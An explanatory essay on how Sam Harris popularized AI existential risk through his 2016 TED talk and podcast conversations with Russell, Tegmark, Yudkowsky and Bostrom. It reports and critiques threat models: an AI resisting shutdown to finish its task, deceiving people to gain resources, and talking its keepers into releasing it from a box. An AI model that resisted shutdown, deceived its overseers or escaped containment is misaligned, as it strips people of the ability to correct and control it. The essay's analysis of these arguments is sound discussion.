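# Sam Harris and the popularization of AI existential risk

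## What did Harris say in his 2016 TED talk, and how many people saw it?

Sam Harris is an American author, neuroscientist and podcast host. Since the mid-2010s he has told large general audiences that artificial intelligence could surpass the people who build it, escape their control and possibly cause human extinction. Most of the reasoning came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. Harris presented it to people who followed him for other reasons, in a short 2015 essay, a 2016 TED talk and then a series of podcast conversations.

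Those other reasons were mostly religion, ethics and the mind. According to the speaker biography beside the transcript of Harris's *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the 2016 talk, he had written five New York Times bestsellers. *The End of Faith*, an attack on religious belief, won the 2005 PEN Award for Nonfiction, and later books took up morality, free will and meditation. He had a philosophy degree from Stanford, a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA and a popular podcast. He is not an AI researcher, and he presented no research of his own on the subject. (Tristan Harris, the technology ethicist who has been a guest on the podcast, is a different person.)

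Harris used little of the field's vocabulary in the talk. He never said "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Nor did he say "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He did speak of "superintelligent AI", which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. He also used the phrase "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's name for a process that might turn AGI into superintelligence. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to improve its own design could quickly pass human ability. Harris mentioned alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, only once, near the end, as a hope.

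### How he came to the subject

Harris came to the subject of AI risk late, through his friend Elon Musk. According to the episode page of This Week in Startups' *Sam Harris on threat of AI, chasm btwn insiders & public* (2017), his "most recent obsession" began with a conversation with Musk. Harris gave a longer account in *Artificial Intelligence*, a spoken piece that survives in a rough transcript. Musk had said in public that AI might threaten human survival more than nuclear weapons do, and many people took this for hyperbole. Harris knew how closely Musk followed the details and found the diagnosis interesting, but he had not spent much time on the question and was unsure what he thought. Musk then brought him to a closed conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico.

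The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme large-scale risks, ran that meeting from 2 to 5 January 2015. The group photograph in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows the three founders of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, Russell, Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, with Harris in the front row. The programme does not list Harris as a speaker. The organisers admitted no press. On the Sunday afternoon, Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. The talk of dates struck Harris. Elsewhere, he had heard people put anything frightening 50 to 100 years away. In San Juan, he recalled, even those doing the work conceded that five to ten years could bring alarming progress.

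Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also influenced Harris, though less directly. By November 2015 it was a bestseller, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) profiled Bostrom at length. After returning from San Juan, Harris answered the annual question of the website Edge, which that year was about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reprints part of the prompt, which mentions Bostrom and superintelligence in its second sentence. Harris's answer also borrows the phrase "the control problem", the title of a chapter in Bostrom's book. In Harris's account, though, Musk and the conference came first.

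*Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (Harris, 2015) is close to a first draft of the TED talk. It already includes the machine that does 20,000 years of work in a week, the perfect labour-saving device that leaves most people "free to starve", the Russians and Chinese hearing rumours from Silicon Valley, and the closing thought that we are building a god. In the essay, Harris also asked whose values a superintelligence should have and whether everyone should get a vote, and he imagined ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and deciding whether to flip the switch. He dropped these points from the talk and added examples involving ants, a chicken and a message from aliens, along with a long complaint about how the subject makes people feel.

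### The argument of the talk

Harris began by telling the audience that he would describe something both terrifying and likely, and that most of them would find it kind of cool. He said that if he had persuaded them that their grandchildren would probably starve, nobody would think "I like this TED Talk," because famine isn't fun, whereas "death by science fiction" is. He added that he couldn't summon the right emotion either, even though he was giving the talk.

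Harris then described two possible futures as doors. Behind the first, humanity permanently stops making better computers. He could think of only a few things that would cause this: nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid or, jokingly, Justin Bieber as president. Behind the second, computers keep improving year after year until machines are smarter than people and start improving themselves, at which point Good's intelligence explosion becomes a danger.

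Harris worried about highly competent machines whose goals differed slightly from ours, and said he did not expect them to be malicious. He explained this with an example that people tend to remember. We do not hate ants and sometimes step around them, but we kill them without a thought when we want to put up a building where they live. Harris said a machine far more capable than we are, conscious or not, might treat us the same way.

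Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, Harris said, must reject at least one of three assumptions.

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Machines already beat people at narrow tasks, and the brain, which is made of atoms, shows that matter can produce general intelligence.
2. We will keep improving our machines. Intelligence is our most valuable resource, and we want cures for Alzheimer's and cancer, better economics and better climate science.
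3. Humans do not stand at or near the peak of possible intelligence.

He called the third "the crucial insight". To illustrate it, he drew a line representing intelligence, with the mathematician John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, at one end, the audience below him, and a chicken further down. He said the line very probably extends well past von Neumann, and that machines would explore the part we cannot picture.

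Harris then argued that speed alone would be enough. He imagined a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he assumed the machine would think a million times faster. In one week it would do a million weeks of thinking, or a little over 19,000 years, which Harris rounded up to 20,000. By the same calculation, a six-month lead in a race between builders would amount to 500,000 years. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption about thinking speed is weaker. A circuit that switches a million times faster does not necessarily produce a mind that thinks a million times faster, because that depends on how many steps each thought takes. Much research also has to wait for experiments, which faster thinking would not speed up. Still, even a factor of a thousand would give about 19 years of work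 in a week, and Harris's question of how anyone could supervise such a mind would remain.

Harris then considered the best case, a machine that does exactly what its owners want. It would end drudgery and most intellectual work. Under present economic arrangements, he expected it to produce a handful of trillionaires and mass unemployment. He added that rival governments might attack first if they heard that a company was about to switch on a machine that could win any war. He also argued that because winning the race means "to win the world", the builders will do whatever is easiest first. This was his objection to the proposal that we stay safe by merging with the machines through brain implants, because building a superintelligence looks easier than building one and also completing neuroscience.

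Harris admitted he had no solution. He wanted more people to think about the problem, and he called for something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests. He said we probably get one chance to set the starting conditions for a system that can rewrite itself.

### What he borrowed

Harris credited two people on stage, Good and Russell. He took from Russell the example of an alien civilisation that writes to say it will land in 50 years and that we should get ready. Harris said we would feel more urgency about that than we feel about AI, though many researchers expect AI to surpass us in a similar amount of time.

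Harris did not mention Bostrom, whose own TED talk had been online for about 14 months. CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes Bostrom describing the usual picture of intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein or the physicist Ed Witten at the other, and saying that this picture is wrong for AI. Harris made the same point with a line from the chicken to von Neumann. Bostrom's book also uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a machine that thinks as we do, only much faster. These ideas were widely shared among people who worried about AI, so Harris was not plagiarizing, but someone who had read Bostrom would have learned little about AI from him.

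The emphasis on emotion seems to be Harris's own. Bostrom opened his talk by granting that some people find the topic "science fiction-y" and moved on. Harris made that reaction his subject, came back to it late in the talk and used the aliens to provoke a different one. His only evidence that people in general react as he described was his own case and his guess about the audience. The transcript marks laughter seven times, mostly at his jokes, so he may have encouraged the reaction he complained about.

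### Objections

Harris acknowledged that the three assumptions set no date, but thought this did not matter. He did not rely on Moore's law or exponential growth, because "any progress is enough". Progress alone is not quite enough, though. If each year's gain were half the previous year's, progress would never stop, but the total would never exceed twice the first year's gain. So Harris must also assume that there is no such ceiling below the human level. The brain shows that matter can reach that level, but not that engineers will find out how.

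Harris also responded to people who said that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years off, calling the time horizon a non sequitur. He quoted a researcher (Andrew Ng, whom he did not name) who had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris said nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a machine safely, and if it takes 60 years, then 50 years of warning is too short. This is his best reply because it shows that a distant arrival date does not by itself mean the work can wait. It does not establish how urgent the work is, because that depends on how long superintelligence will take to arrive and how long the safety work will take, and both are unknown.

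His list of things that might halt progress also omits a decision by governments to stop, or to stop at a certain point. Every serious item on it is a catastrophe, and Harris told the audience that there was "no brake to pull". He may have been right about the incentives, but he asserted this without arguing for it.

The question of hostility matters more. The three assumptions imply that machines will one day be much smarter than we are, but not what goals they will have. To argue that they would be dangerous, Harris relied on the ants and on the claim that the slightest divergence in goals could destroy us. The obvious objection is that we will design the machines, whereas ants did not design us. He addressed this only briefly in 2016. He did so much better some years later, after the release of GPT-4, as a guest on The Diary Of CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*. There he imagined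 that dogs had invented humans to look after them. This would have gone well for most dogs for 10,000 years. But if a disease that killed 90 per cent of its victims began to pass from dogs to people, we would kill the dogs, and they would never know why. He added that evolution built us to have as many children as possible, yet we mostly don't try to. So designing something does not guarantee that it will keep to its intended purpose.

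In the same interview, Harris responded to the hope that greater intelligence brings better ethics. He argued that there must be many possible minds above the human level, and that more of them will be out of line with human welfare than in line with it. This is a real argument for the missing step, because it shows that safety will not come by accident. But engineers do not pick minds at random, so it leaves open how hard safety is to achieve on purpose. Harris openly said that the disagreement rested on an intuition. He felt that the smarter party is inherently dangerous to the dumber one, and he could not understand people who did not share that feeling.

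*It's not Intelligence* (2016), posted on the blog Conscious Entities within weeks of the talk's release, criticized Harris on different grounds. It called his case more sensible than most because he did not rely on accelerating progress, but objected that he had not said what the machines were supposed to be getting better *at*. Harris had measured people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. The objection is fair when applied to his spectrum of intelligence, which includes a chicken. A machine can far outdo us at some things and lag at others, as Harris's own example of narrow AI shows, and then "smarter than we are" has no clear meaning. His argument about speed is less vulnerable because it doesn't need such a scale, only a machine that matches a team of ordinary researchers and runs much faster.

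### The audience

Harris gave the talk at TEDSummit in June 2016. TED released it on 29 September and put it on YouTube on 19 October. The Future of Life Institute, which had hosted Harris in Puerto Rico, helped to spread it. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) summarised the talk's three assumptions for the institute's readers in the first week of October. By January 2017 Harris was a panellist himself, alongside Musk, Russell, Bostrom and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, in a discussion moderated by Tegmark and recorded in the institute's *Superintelligence* (2017).

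TED's page for Harris's talk showed 6,197,515 views on 10 May 2024. An undated and evidently older copy of the page showed 5,024,015. The talk had about 3.7 million views on YouTube in June 2026.

TED's view count for the talk may already include YouTube views, so adding the YouTube figure could count them twice. Torgovnick May (2013), in *The 20 most popular TED Talks, as of this moment*, explained on TED's blog that its ranking counted views on every platform TED tracked, including TED.com, YouTube, iTunes, embedded players and downloads. Tubefilter's *TED Talks Gets 500 Million Views in 5 Years* (2011) reported that YouTube accounted for 14 per cent of the 500 million total views TED had announced that year. Academic researchers have treated the two counts as separate measures. Sugimoto and Thelwall's *Scholars on Soap Boxes* counted 620 million views on the pages of TED's site and 112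 million on YouTube in 2012, and Foung and Kwan's 2022 replication, *Science Communication through TED Talks*, also kept them apart. The safer figure to quote for Harris's talk is about 6.2 million views by May 2024, which includes YouTube if TED still counted as it did in 2013. If TED no longer included YouTube views, the two figures add up to nearly 10 million.

Either figure is high for a TED talk. Talks in Sugimoto and Thelwall's collection averaged 517,437 views on the TED site. Harris's 2024 figure is about twelve times that, although it had far longer to grow than their counts from 2012.

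Harris's lead over other talks on the same danger is smaller. On the mirror site, his talk has 5,024,015 views and *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015) has 4,632,705, a difference of 8 per cent. The copies are undated, so that gap is uncertain. The YouTube counts are more reliable to compare because both come from June 2026. Harris had 3.7 million views and Bostrom had 2.7 million, although Bostrom's video had been up a year and a half longer. *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017) had 1,465,832 views on the mirror site, less than a third of Harris's figure, but it was also the newest of the three talks. Harris drew the largest audience, but Bostrom had already reached one of the same order with a drier talk and without a bestselling author's following.

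None of these counts include people who heard Harris on the radio. NPR's *TED Radio Hour*, a programme based on TED talks, ran a segment with him in September 2017 and appears to have repeated it in 2019.

View counts measure plays of a video, so they don't show how many people saw it. One person who watches three times can add three views, a class of thirty in front of one screen may add one, and someone who leaves early can count as much as someone who watches to the end. Sugimoto and Thelwall warned that design or marketing decisions might inflate the counts on TED's site. They also found that videos tended to draw more comments per view when viewers liked them less, so lively discussion doesn't show that viewers agreed.

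## What did his podcast pass on from Russell, Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Bostrom?

Harris discussed AI risk on his podcast nine months before his TED talk. The Making Sense (2015) page for episode 18, dated 23 September 2015, lists it among the topics he discussed with Tegmark, after the foundations of science and the nature of the universe. Physics was evidently the main topic, since Harris published the transcript as *The Multiverse & You (& You & You & You…)* (2016). The show was then called *Waking Up*, and Harris had renamed it *Making Sense* by March 2019.

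Harris had more time on his podcast than on stage, where he had a few minutes for each idea and nobody to contradict him. Guests who had worked on AI risk for years could talk for an hour or two, and he could raise the common doubts with them.

### Audience and paywall

The size of the podcast's audience is hard to establish. One account credits it with an average of more than a million downloads per episode, but the figure is undated and doesn't identify who counted, so it is weak evidence. Net Influencer, a website about influencer marketing, put the YouTube average at 50,000 to 70,000 views per episode and ranked the show seventh among Apple's science podcasts in January 2023. My Podcast Data's *Making Sense with Sam Harris* ranked it tenth among science podcasts on Spotify in Britain and thirteenth in the United States on 4 June 2026. Rankings don't measure audience size, and the total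 could be many times the YouTube figure because many people listen to podcasts only on other platforms. On YouTube alone, the TED talk has had at least fifty times the views of a typical episode.

A paywall now limits the reach further. Non-subscribers get about the first 55 minutes of the episode with Yudkowsky, which runs for more than two hours. Going by the timings in MIRI's complete transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, the free portion covers what intelligence is and why a clever machine need not have sensible goals. It ends just after they turn to whether anyone could keep such a machine locked up. Yudkowsky's arguments about deception, warning signs and speed all come later.

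People who listened in 2018 probably heard the full episodes. An archived page for the Bostrom episode, *Will We Destroy the Future?*, apparently saved in March 2019, offers the audio to play or download. By 3 August 2020, an archived copy of the Making Sense subscription page shows, Harris was selling access to "all full episodes". The paywall probably arrived between those dates, although a download button doesn't prove that the file was complete. Near the end of the Yudkowsky episode, Harris also mentioned "someone who has followed us this long", which suggests that he didn't expect most of his audience to have been cut off an hour earlier.

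### Russell and Tegmark

Russell came on the podcast in November 2016, within two months of the release of Harris's TED talk, to discuss how to build AI that is compatible with human well-being. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to reach it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine may sacrifice that thing more thoroughly. Russell's central idea is that machines should instead start out unsure of what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood them. Russell set this out in his own TED talk the following year.

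Harris passed on Russell's warning more than his remedy. He and Yudkowsky mentioned Russell several times in their two-hour conversation but never discussed his proposal. Yudkowsky credited Russell with the term "AI alignment" and quoted his line that you can't bring the coffee if you're dead, meaning that even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Harris had just made the same point about a machine trying to cure Alzheimer's disease. Yudkowsky also repeated Russell's story of the approaching aliens, which Harris had told at TED. Russell returned in 2019 with the historian George Dyson and the psychologist Alison Gopnik for a programme that Edge's *Sam Harris: Making Sense Podcast* put at nearly four hours. The Making Sense episode list shows a third appearance, with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing current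 AI.

Tegmark's main AI episode was number 94 of Making Sense, *Frontiers of Intelligence*, released on 29 August 2017. His book *Life 3.0*, then new, sorts living things by what they can redesign. Evolution fixes both the body and the behaviour of Life 1.0, such as bacteria. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can learn new "software", such as a language or a trade, but are mostly stuck with the bodies they have. Life 3.0 could change both its software and its body at will.

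One listener's *Notes* on the episode show some of what came across. They begin with the benefits of superintelligence, which Harris had treated at TED largely as a source of further trouble. They record Tegmark's example of telling a machine to take you to the airport as fast as possible, when you also want to arrive alive and without a police escort. They also record the claim that once the best narrow systems are combined and reach some minimum level of generality, the result will probably surpass us immediately. Harris made the same argument to Yudkowsky five months later, saying that his phone already beats everyone at arithmetic, so a general AI with the phone's abilities would never be merely "human-level", a phrase he called a mirage. On containment, the listener wrote that it is harder than people think, and then that "we likely can just 'unplug' it", presumably a slip for "can't".

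### Yudkowsky

Harris introduced Yudkowsky on 6 February 2018 as "a much requested guest" with "quite the cult following", so some of the audience already knew his ideas and wanted to hear more. Yudkowsky had taught himself instead of going to high school, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and spent about twenty years working on how to build a very capable AI that does a particular thing without destroying the world as a side effect.

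Harris began by defining intelligence as the ability to meet goals across a range of environments, flexibly and not by rote. Yudkowsky accepted this and made it more exact. He imagined an agent ranking every possible future from least to most preferred, and said that the more intelligent the agent is, the further up that ranking it can push what actually happens. The definition doesn't specify which futures an agent prefers, and most of what followed depends on that omission.

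Yudkowsky then explained the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Harris thought it came from Bostrom. Yudkowsky thought he had probably said "paperclips" first, on an old mailing list, and complained that the story had changed in the retelling. In the popular version, somebody tells a factory AI to make paperclips and it takes the order too far. Yudkowsky thought nobody at Google was dumb enough to give that order. He worried that engineers don't know how to give a powerful system a particular goal and make it stick, so it may end up with a random one. In his version, paperclips stand for anything worthless.

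Yudkowsky defended what Bostrom had named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Many people doubt this because they find it hard to believe that something so clever would do something so stupid. In Yudkowsky's example, a rich visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. We would become very good at making paperclips, and we would still grow food and do research because both would help us make more. He argued that a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason just as well as we would, without being paid.

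Harris was slow to accept this point. In his books on ethics he had argued that facts about well-being settle what is good, and he told Yudkowsky that he was "actually one of those people" who think intelligence and good values converge, at least where human well-being is concerned. He offered a brilliant psychopath as an example of intelligence without good values, and Yudkowsky warned him that sceptics would attribute the psychopathy to a brain defect. They resolved the question by separating knowledge from motive. A machine might know everything about what is good for people and still not act on it, because its design makes its actions depend only on the number of paperclips. Harris accepted this, which did not require him to give up his moral theory.

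The thesis shows only that a capable machine with bad goals is possible. To argue that one is likely, Yudkowsky used a comparison with evolution that Harris later brought to a much larger audience on *The Diary Of A CEO*. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network little by little to improve its score. Yudkowsky expected a general intelligence trained this way to drift from its target, as humans have drifted from spreading their genes. Harris said he had first heard the comparison from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, and added that natural selection could never have foreseen a conversation like the one he was having. The comparison is weakened by the fact that engineers can test and retrain a network, whereas evolution could not notice that humans had taken up contraception and correct the design. Yudkowsky answered that engineers see only how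 a network behaves on the surface, and that a safe version might take two years longer to build than a sloppy one, which would already exist by then.

Harris also asked why anyone should expect a machine to lie, since to most people that sounds like mistaking it for a person. Yudkowsky replied with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps. If explorers found an alien machine with superconductors inside, they could guess that somebody had designed it without knowing what it was for, because so many purposes require efficient use of energy. Deception is also useful for many goals. A conman fools people to get their money, whether or not he enjoys it. A system that understood humans would predict that they give more resources to a machine they trust.

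Here Harris suspected that many AI researchers resisted these concerns because of a hidden mysticism, a belief that only a biological brain can have general intelligence. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying most sceptics in the field would reject that belief and accuse Harris of attacking a straw man. His own explanation was more charitable than Harris's, though his opinions were more extreme. He thought the researchers spent months getting a program to draw pictures of birds, so they couldn't imagine anyone taking the trouble to teach one to deceive, and they forgot that a general learner wouldn't need to be taught.

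Yudkowsky next argued that there would never be a fire alarm for AGI. The argument was new to Harris, who had not read Yudkowsky's essay on it. In experiments, psychologists let smoke seep into a room where three people were working, and someone reacted only about a third of the time. Each person saw the others keeping calm and kept calm too. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, and he argued that nothing would do this for AGI. Whatever a machine achieved, respectable people could go on saying that AGI was decades away. He recalled that two years before the Wright brothers flew, one of them had said flight was fifty years away, and that the physicist Enrico Fermi had said much the same about a nuclear chain reaction. These examples show that people close to an invention can be badly wrong about when it will arrive. But they include only inventions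 that came sooner than expected, and someone could list just as many machines that experts expected soon and are still waiting for. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, since he concluded that AGI might be two years away or fifty.

Yudkowsky's last main argument concerned speed, and it revised Harris's claim in his TED talk that self-improvement was how AI would reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky said he too would have stressed self-improvement ten years earlier, but that AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, had changed his mind. Without redesigning itself, AlphaZero had learned Go and chess from scratch in less than a day, well enough to beat the top programs that people had spent years refining. (He had earlier lost money betting that its predecessor, AlphaGo, would not beat the human champion.) He thought there was a substantial probability that an AGI would become enormously powerful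 within a year. Harris added that human brains are nowhere near forty times the size of chimpanzees' brains, yet human achievements exceed theirs by some ridiculous factor.

AlphaZero is weaker evidence than Harris or Yudkowsky allowed. A program can easily play millions of games of Go against itself and learn exactly who won each one. Nobody can practice medicine, war or business that way. The economist Robin Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky that such systems are narrow and that progress will look different once they become general. Harris was right to ask for the best version of Hanson's case, but he asked Yudkowsky, who gave it one sentence. Hanson himself was a guest three episodes later, under the title "Hidden Motives".

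Yudkowsky's most drastic proposal of the evening was that the builders of the first AGI should use it for one narrow task, disabling the graphics chips of anyone else who seemed to be building another. This would amount to one group policing the world's computers by force, but Harris did not ask who would have the right to do it. He asked instead what Yudkowsky could say to listeners who had followed the argument for two hours and still felt nothing, a worry about emotion that had also run through Harris's TED talk. Yudkowsky also said that cryptocurrency donors had left MIRI with enough money, and he invited brilliant computer scientists in the audience to apply for jobs there.

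### Bostrom

By the time Bostrom appeared in March 2019, listeners had already heard his best-known ideas about AI from other people. Harris had cited *Superintelligence* for the idea that the scale of intelligence extends far beyond any human genius, and Yudkowsky had explained the orthogonality thesis. The topics listed on the episode page, Making Sense's *Will We Destroy the Future?* (2019), range from utilitarianism and nuclear deterrence to the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, but do not include AI.

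The central idea was Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it, such as a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen. He argues that we have avoided drawing one more through luck than care, and that we cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it. The protection he considers is surveillance thorough enough to stop a lone individual, which explains why the list includes "turnkey totalitarianism". The hypothesis gave people worried about AI a more general reason to doubt that each new technology will turn out well just because earlier ones did. Harris's team re-released the conversation in November 2023 as a 93-minute *Best of Making Sense* episode.

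### Guests who disagreed

Harris also invited people who thought the danger was exaggerated. The physicist David Deutsch, who appeared twice in the early years, argued that any AI we build will be an extension of ourselves, like our children, who may differ from us but grow up in our culture. When Yudkowsky objected on his own episode that nobody can make a machine friendly by definition, Harris tried to "do justice" to Deutsch by explaining that he accepted that a disastrous machine was possible but thought we would have to be incredibly stupid to build one. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had said he would just unplug a troublesome AI or shoot it. Harris summarized both objections for Yudkowsky, and neither Deutsch nor Tyson was there to defend them.

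Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, appeared on episode 84, "Landscapes of Mind", in 2017. His essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published that spring, objected to ranking intelligence on a single scale, much as *Conscious Entities* had objected to the TED talk. He also argued that thinking cannot produce discoveries without slow experiments in the real world. Harris's remark about his phone partly answers the first point, because a machine's abilities can be uneven and still exceed ours on every dimension that matters. Yudkowsky made the reply more concrete. Chimpanzees may be better than we are at fishing for ants with a stick, but that skill counts for little in the world economy, and we could end up contributing about as much to an economy run by machines as chimpanzees do to ours. Neither reply resolves Kelly's second point, which is a stronger objection to a very fast rise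 than to superintelligence itself.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen appeared on episode 324, "Debating the Future of AI", in 2023, soon after publishing the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the fear of killer AI a category error, arguing that evolution gave living things a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it doesn't want anything. But the coffee machine that Harris and Yudkowsky discussed in 2018 has no survival instinct either, and it resists being switched off because it has a task to finish. Andreessen's argument would hold for a program that only answers questions, but it is much less reassuring about one that pursues a goal over many steps.

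### From thought experiments to companies

Yudkowsky returned in September 2025 with Soares to discuss their new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The episode, *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), lists the alignment problem among its topics, as in 2018, but also lists ChatGPT, deception by language models and the real-world consequences of systems already in use. Seven years earlier, Yudkowsky had to talk about conmen and superconductors to make the idea of a deceptive machine plausible. The free version of the new episode lasted 36 minutes.

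Tristan Harris, the technology ethicist, discussed the race between AI companies on the podcast in April 2026, in an episode titled *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026). His emphasis was almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's. In 2018 Yudkowsky had called the arms race the "little big problem", because a race hardly matters if none of the competitors knows how to build a safe machine. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris calls the race the only story that matters and traces copyright disputes, teenage suicides and lost jobs to it. The two claims are compatible, but Yudkowsky's points to more research as the remedy, while Tristan Harris's points to agreements between companies and governments.

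Sam Harris also observed that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had once been as worried as anyone and were now two of about five people running the AI race. Musk's warnings had first drawn Harris to the subject, but Harris now called him the most depressing case study of what social media can do to a life.

One of Sam Harris's questions had hardly changed since 2018. He said he still had "no theory of mind" for well-informed people who weren't worried. Tristan Harris replied that some had salaries that depended on optimism and that others were lying and building bunkers, but he didn't name anyone at that point. Sam Harris was also puzzled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had taken so long to become alarmed. He said Hinton hadn't really received more information, but then explained that progress had suddenly gone much faster than anyone expected, which is itself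 information and a sensible reason to change one's mind about urgency.

Tristan Harris had a similar experience. Around 2015, he attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. He was annoyed that people there were fixated on AI while social media was already doing damage. He changed his mind in January 2023, when friends inside AI laboratories called him about the capabilities that were coming. His case and Hinton's count somewhat against the claim that AGI would have no fire alarm, since rapid progress alarmed some people who had ignored the arguments. It didn't alarm everyone, and Sam Harris named Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, as one who remained unmoved.

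The podcast has since covered several aspects of AI. In episode 479, according to Anghami's description, the investor Vinod Khosla discusses mass job losses and how to redistribute the gains from AI. Podurama's *Making Sense with Sam Harris podcast* lists four more AI episodes between July and early November 2026: Cameron Berg on whether AI is already conscious, Ryan Greenblatt on misalignment and the loss of control, the journalist Kevin Roose on the race to AGI, and Sherry Turkle on artificial intimacy. In that listing, Berg's and Greenblatt's episodes run for about an hour and a half each, while Roose's and Turkle's stop after just over twenty minutes. Non-subscribers could therefore hear far more about misalignment in September 2026 than they now can from the 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky.

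## Did listeners change their minds?

Neil deGrasse Tyson heard Harris and Yudkowsky discuss his plan to unplug a troublesome AI, and a week after the episode came out he told an audience that it had changed his mind. This is the best-documented case of Harris's podcast persuading a listener. The evidence about other listeners is indirect and comes from surveys of people who joined effective altruism and from experiments with talks, articles and videos by other people.

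### Neil deGrasse Tyson

Tyson directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York and moderates an annual public debate at the American Museum of Natural History, which houses it. The debate on 13 February 2018 was about AI. The panellists from Google, IBM and the robot maker iRobot thought AGI was too far off to worry about yet. The two academics, Tegmark and the computer scientist Michael Wellman, wanted people to start preparing. None of the panellists discussed whether we could contain a dangerous machine, but Tyson raised the question in a story he told after the last audience question. The story appears near the end of the transcript of the museum's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018).

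Tyson described "an A.I. epiphany I had two days ago". Until then he had been confident that he could unplug an unruly AI or shoot it. Then he heard Harris repeat his remark about this on a podcast to a guest who worked on AI. Tyson had forgotten the guest's name, but it was almost certainly Yudkowsky, since Harris had put the remark to him in the episode released on 6 February. As Tyson remembered it, the guest replied that the AI "gets out of the box every time".

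This is the AI-box argument, the claim that isolating a superintelligent AI would fail because it could persuade its keepers to release it. Even if the AI runs on a computer with no connection to the internet or to any machinery, somebody has to read what it writes for it to be of any use, and that person can release it. An AI that understood people far better than they understand themselves might persuade that person to do so. The same reasoning applies to Tyson's plug, because the AI would only have to persuade whoever was standing next to the plug not to pull it.

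Tyson retold the argument with an example of his own. Some chimpanzees suspect that something bad will happen in a certain room, so they agree to stay out of it. Humans who want to catch one throw in a banana and capture the chimp that goes in after it. The chimps' plan was sensible, but they had not imagined the banana. Tyson concluded that we don't need to know what the AI would say to its keeper, only that it could think of solutions that we can't.

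The banana example is a good answer to someone who feels safe because he cannot think of a way out. It does not establish that the AI would escape every time, which remains a prediction because nobody has ever boxed a superintelligence. Unlike the chimps, the AI's keepers would also design the room. They could limit the AI to answers they can check, or require several people to agree before anyone opened the box. These precautions would make escape harder, but anyone who relied on them would still be guessing what something smarter than their designers could do.

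Tyson was clearly persuaded that his own plan would not work. It is harder to tell how much more he believed, because he ended with a joke: "Yes, we're all going to die. No." He was also an unusual listener, because he heard a podcast host describe his opinion to an expert who then rejected it, and he had a stage from which to report the result. Still, he gave the worried side the last word of the evening and passed the argument on to an audience that had come to hear about AI in general.

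About five years later, Tyson sounded much less worried. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* is undated, but the stories linked from it suggest that he gave the keynote it describes, at a conference called Rev 4, around June 2023. He accepted that AI needed some guidance and checks and balances. He dismissed the idea of mechanized AI overlords, and he doubted the industry leaders who were telling everyone to be afraid, saying "we presume they understand what they're talking about". He had not strictly contradicted himself, since someone can dismiss robot overlords and still believe that a superintelligence would talk its way out of a box. But someone asked him that day whether he was optimistic or pessimistic about AI, and if he had still felt the force of his epiphany, he would probably have mentioned it.

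By March 2026 Tyson was more alarmed than he had been in 2018. That month he gave the closing remarks at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), where the panel included Soares, former Google head Eric Schmidt and four academics. Tyson said that people had adapted to one advance after another, from chess programs to satellite navigation, and would adapt to most of what came next. He made an exception for AI that surpasses human intelligence. "I have to agree with Nate," he said. "That branch of AI is lethal." He said that nobody should build it and that countries should agree on this by treaty. His model was the Cold War, when the knowledge that a nuclear exchange would kill everyone led governments to negotiate.

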